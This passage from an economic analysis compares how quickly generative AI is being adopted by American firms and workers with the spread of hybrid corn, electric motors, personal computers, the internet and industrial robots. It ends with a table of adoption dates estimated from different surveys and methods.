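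### Corn, motors and computers

On a logistic curve, adoption takes 4.4 / b years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, where b is the curve's annual growth rate. Griliches found that hybrid corn took about four years to do this among Iowa's farmers. On the BTOS figures, AI would take about nine years with a ceiling of 100% and about five with a ceiling of 40%.

Hybrid corn may be an easy case, because a farmer could plant the seed with the equipment he already had and compare his harvest with his neighbour's by autumn. Electric power required much more change from its users, as the economist Paul David described in a 1990 paper comparing the computer with the electric dynamo. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920. At first, many factories replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried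 power to the machines. Large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after factories had given machines their own motors and rearranged the floor.

How long factories took to electrify depends on the starting point and on what is counted. Electric motors took nearly 40 years to supply half of factories' power if one starts from Edison's first power stations in the early 1880s, but about 20 if one starts from 1899. Goldschlag cites a study in which motors reached 78% of factory capacity 45 years after their first use in a factory, which would be about 1929. He also cites one that put electricity at only 53% of manufacturing horsepower that year. The second figure is probably lower because it left out power that factories generated themselves.

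Generative AI is most often compared with the personal computer and the internet. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch. Adoption was only about 20% for the internet two years after its launch and for the personal computer three years after. The researchers found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer.

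They dated the computer from the IBM PC of 1981 and the internet from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995. Other starting dates are also reasonable. Apple began selling the Apple II in 1977, and the World Wide Web became public in 1991, which would make the internet six years old instead of two when its use was measured. Generative AI could equally date from 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3 to developers. The table shows how these choices affect the comparison of use at work. It uses the figure Goldschlag cites for computers, 24.6% of workers in 1984, and the Real-Time Population Survey's current estimate for generative AI, 33.3% in August 2024.

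| Technology and launch | Years to the measurement | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI from ChatGPT, 2022 | 1.7 | 20 points |
| Generative AI from GPT-3, 2020 | 4.2 | 8 points |
| Computers from the IBM PC, 1981 | About 3 | 8 points |
| Computers from the Apple II, 1977 | About 7 | 3 points |

Generative AI spread at the same speed as computers or about six times as fast, depending on the launch years. ChatGPT and the IBM PC are probably the fairest pair, since each was the first version that ordinary offices bought or used in large numbers. But the 1984 figure includes people using mainframe terminals, which offices had before the personal computer existed, so it overstates how fast computers spread.

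The later stretch of the curve doesn't depend on a launch year. The share of workers using computers took 13 years to go from 24.6% to 49.8%. The share using generative AI was already 45.2% in May 2026, and at the previous year's pace it would have passed half around November. Some of the difference is due to cost, because firms adopting computers in 1984 had to buy a machine for each desk, and firms adopting chatbots in 2026 already have those machines.

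The history of industrial robots is a reason not to assume that every firm will eventually adopt a technology. The first robot went into a factory in 1961, but by 2021 only 12% of American manufacturing establishments had any, according to Goldschlag's figures. Among makers of transport equipment, the share was 31%. Someone who assumed in 1980 that every factory would eventually have robots would have set the midpoint of adoption at 50%, which manufacturing had still not reached in 2021.

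### The dates side by side

The table collects the dates that these methods give for American firms and workers.

| Criterion | Data series | Resulting date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One business in ten uses AI | BTOS, old question | October 2025 | Leaves out most office use |
| One business in ten uses AI | BTOS, old figures converted to the new question | Between before September 2023 and autumn 2024 | Nobody measured the conversion before November 2025 |
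| One business in five uses AI | BTOS, new question | May 2026, or June with six-survey averages | Arbitrary threshold |
| Half of businesses pay for AI | Ramp | March or April 2026 | Covers only Ramp's customers |
| One small business in ten pays for AI | JPMorganChase, 2019 and 2025 cohorts | 2025 | Misses free use |
| Midpoint, ceiling of 40% | BTOS, new question | March 2026 | Growth sped up afterwards |
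| Midpoint, ceiling of 100% | BTOS, new question | December 2028 | Assumes that every firm will adopt |
| Midpoint, ceiling of 100% | BTOS, old question | About the end of 2029 | Leaves out most office use |
| Midpoint, ceiling of 100% | BTOS, both questions treated as one | May 2028 | Counts the rewording as growth |
| Change in trend | BTOS, old question | August 2024 | The method finds a bend even in a smooth curve |
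| Half of workers use generative AI | Real-Time Population Survey | About November 2026 | Projected from the previous year's growth |
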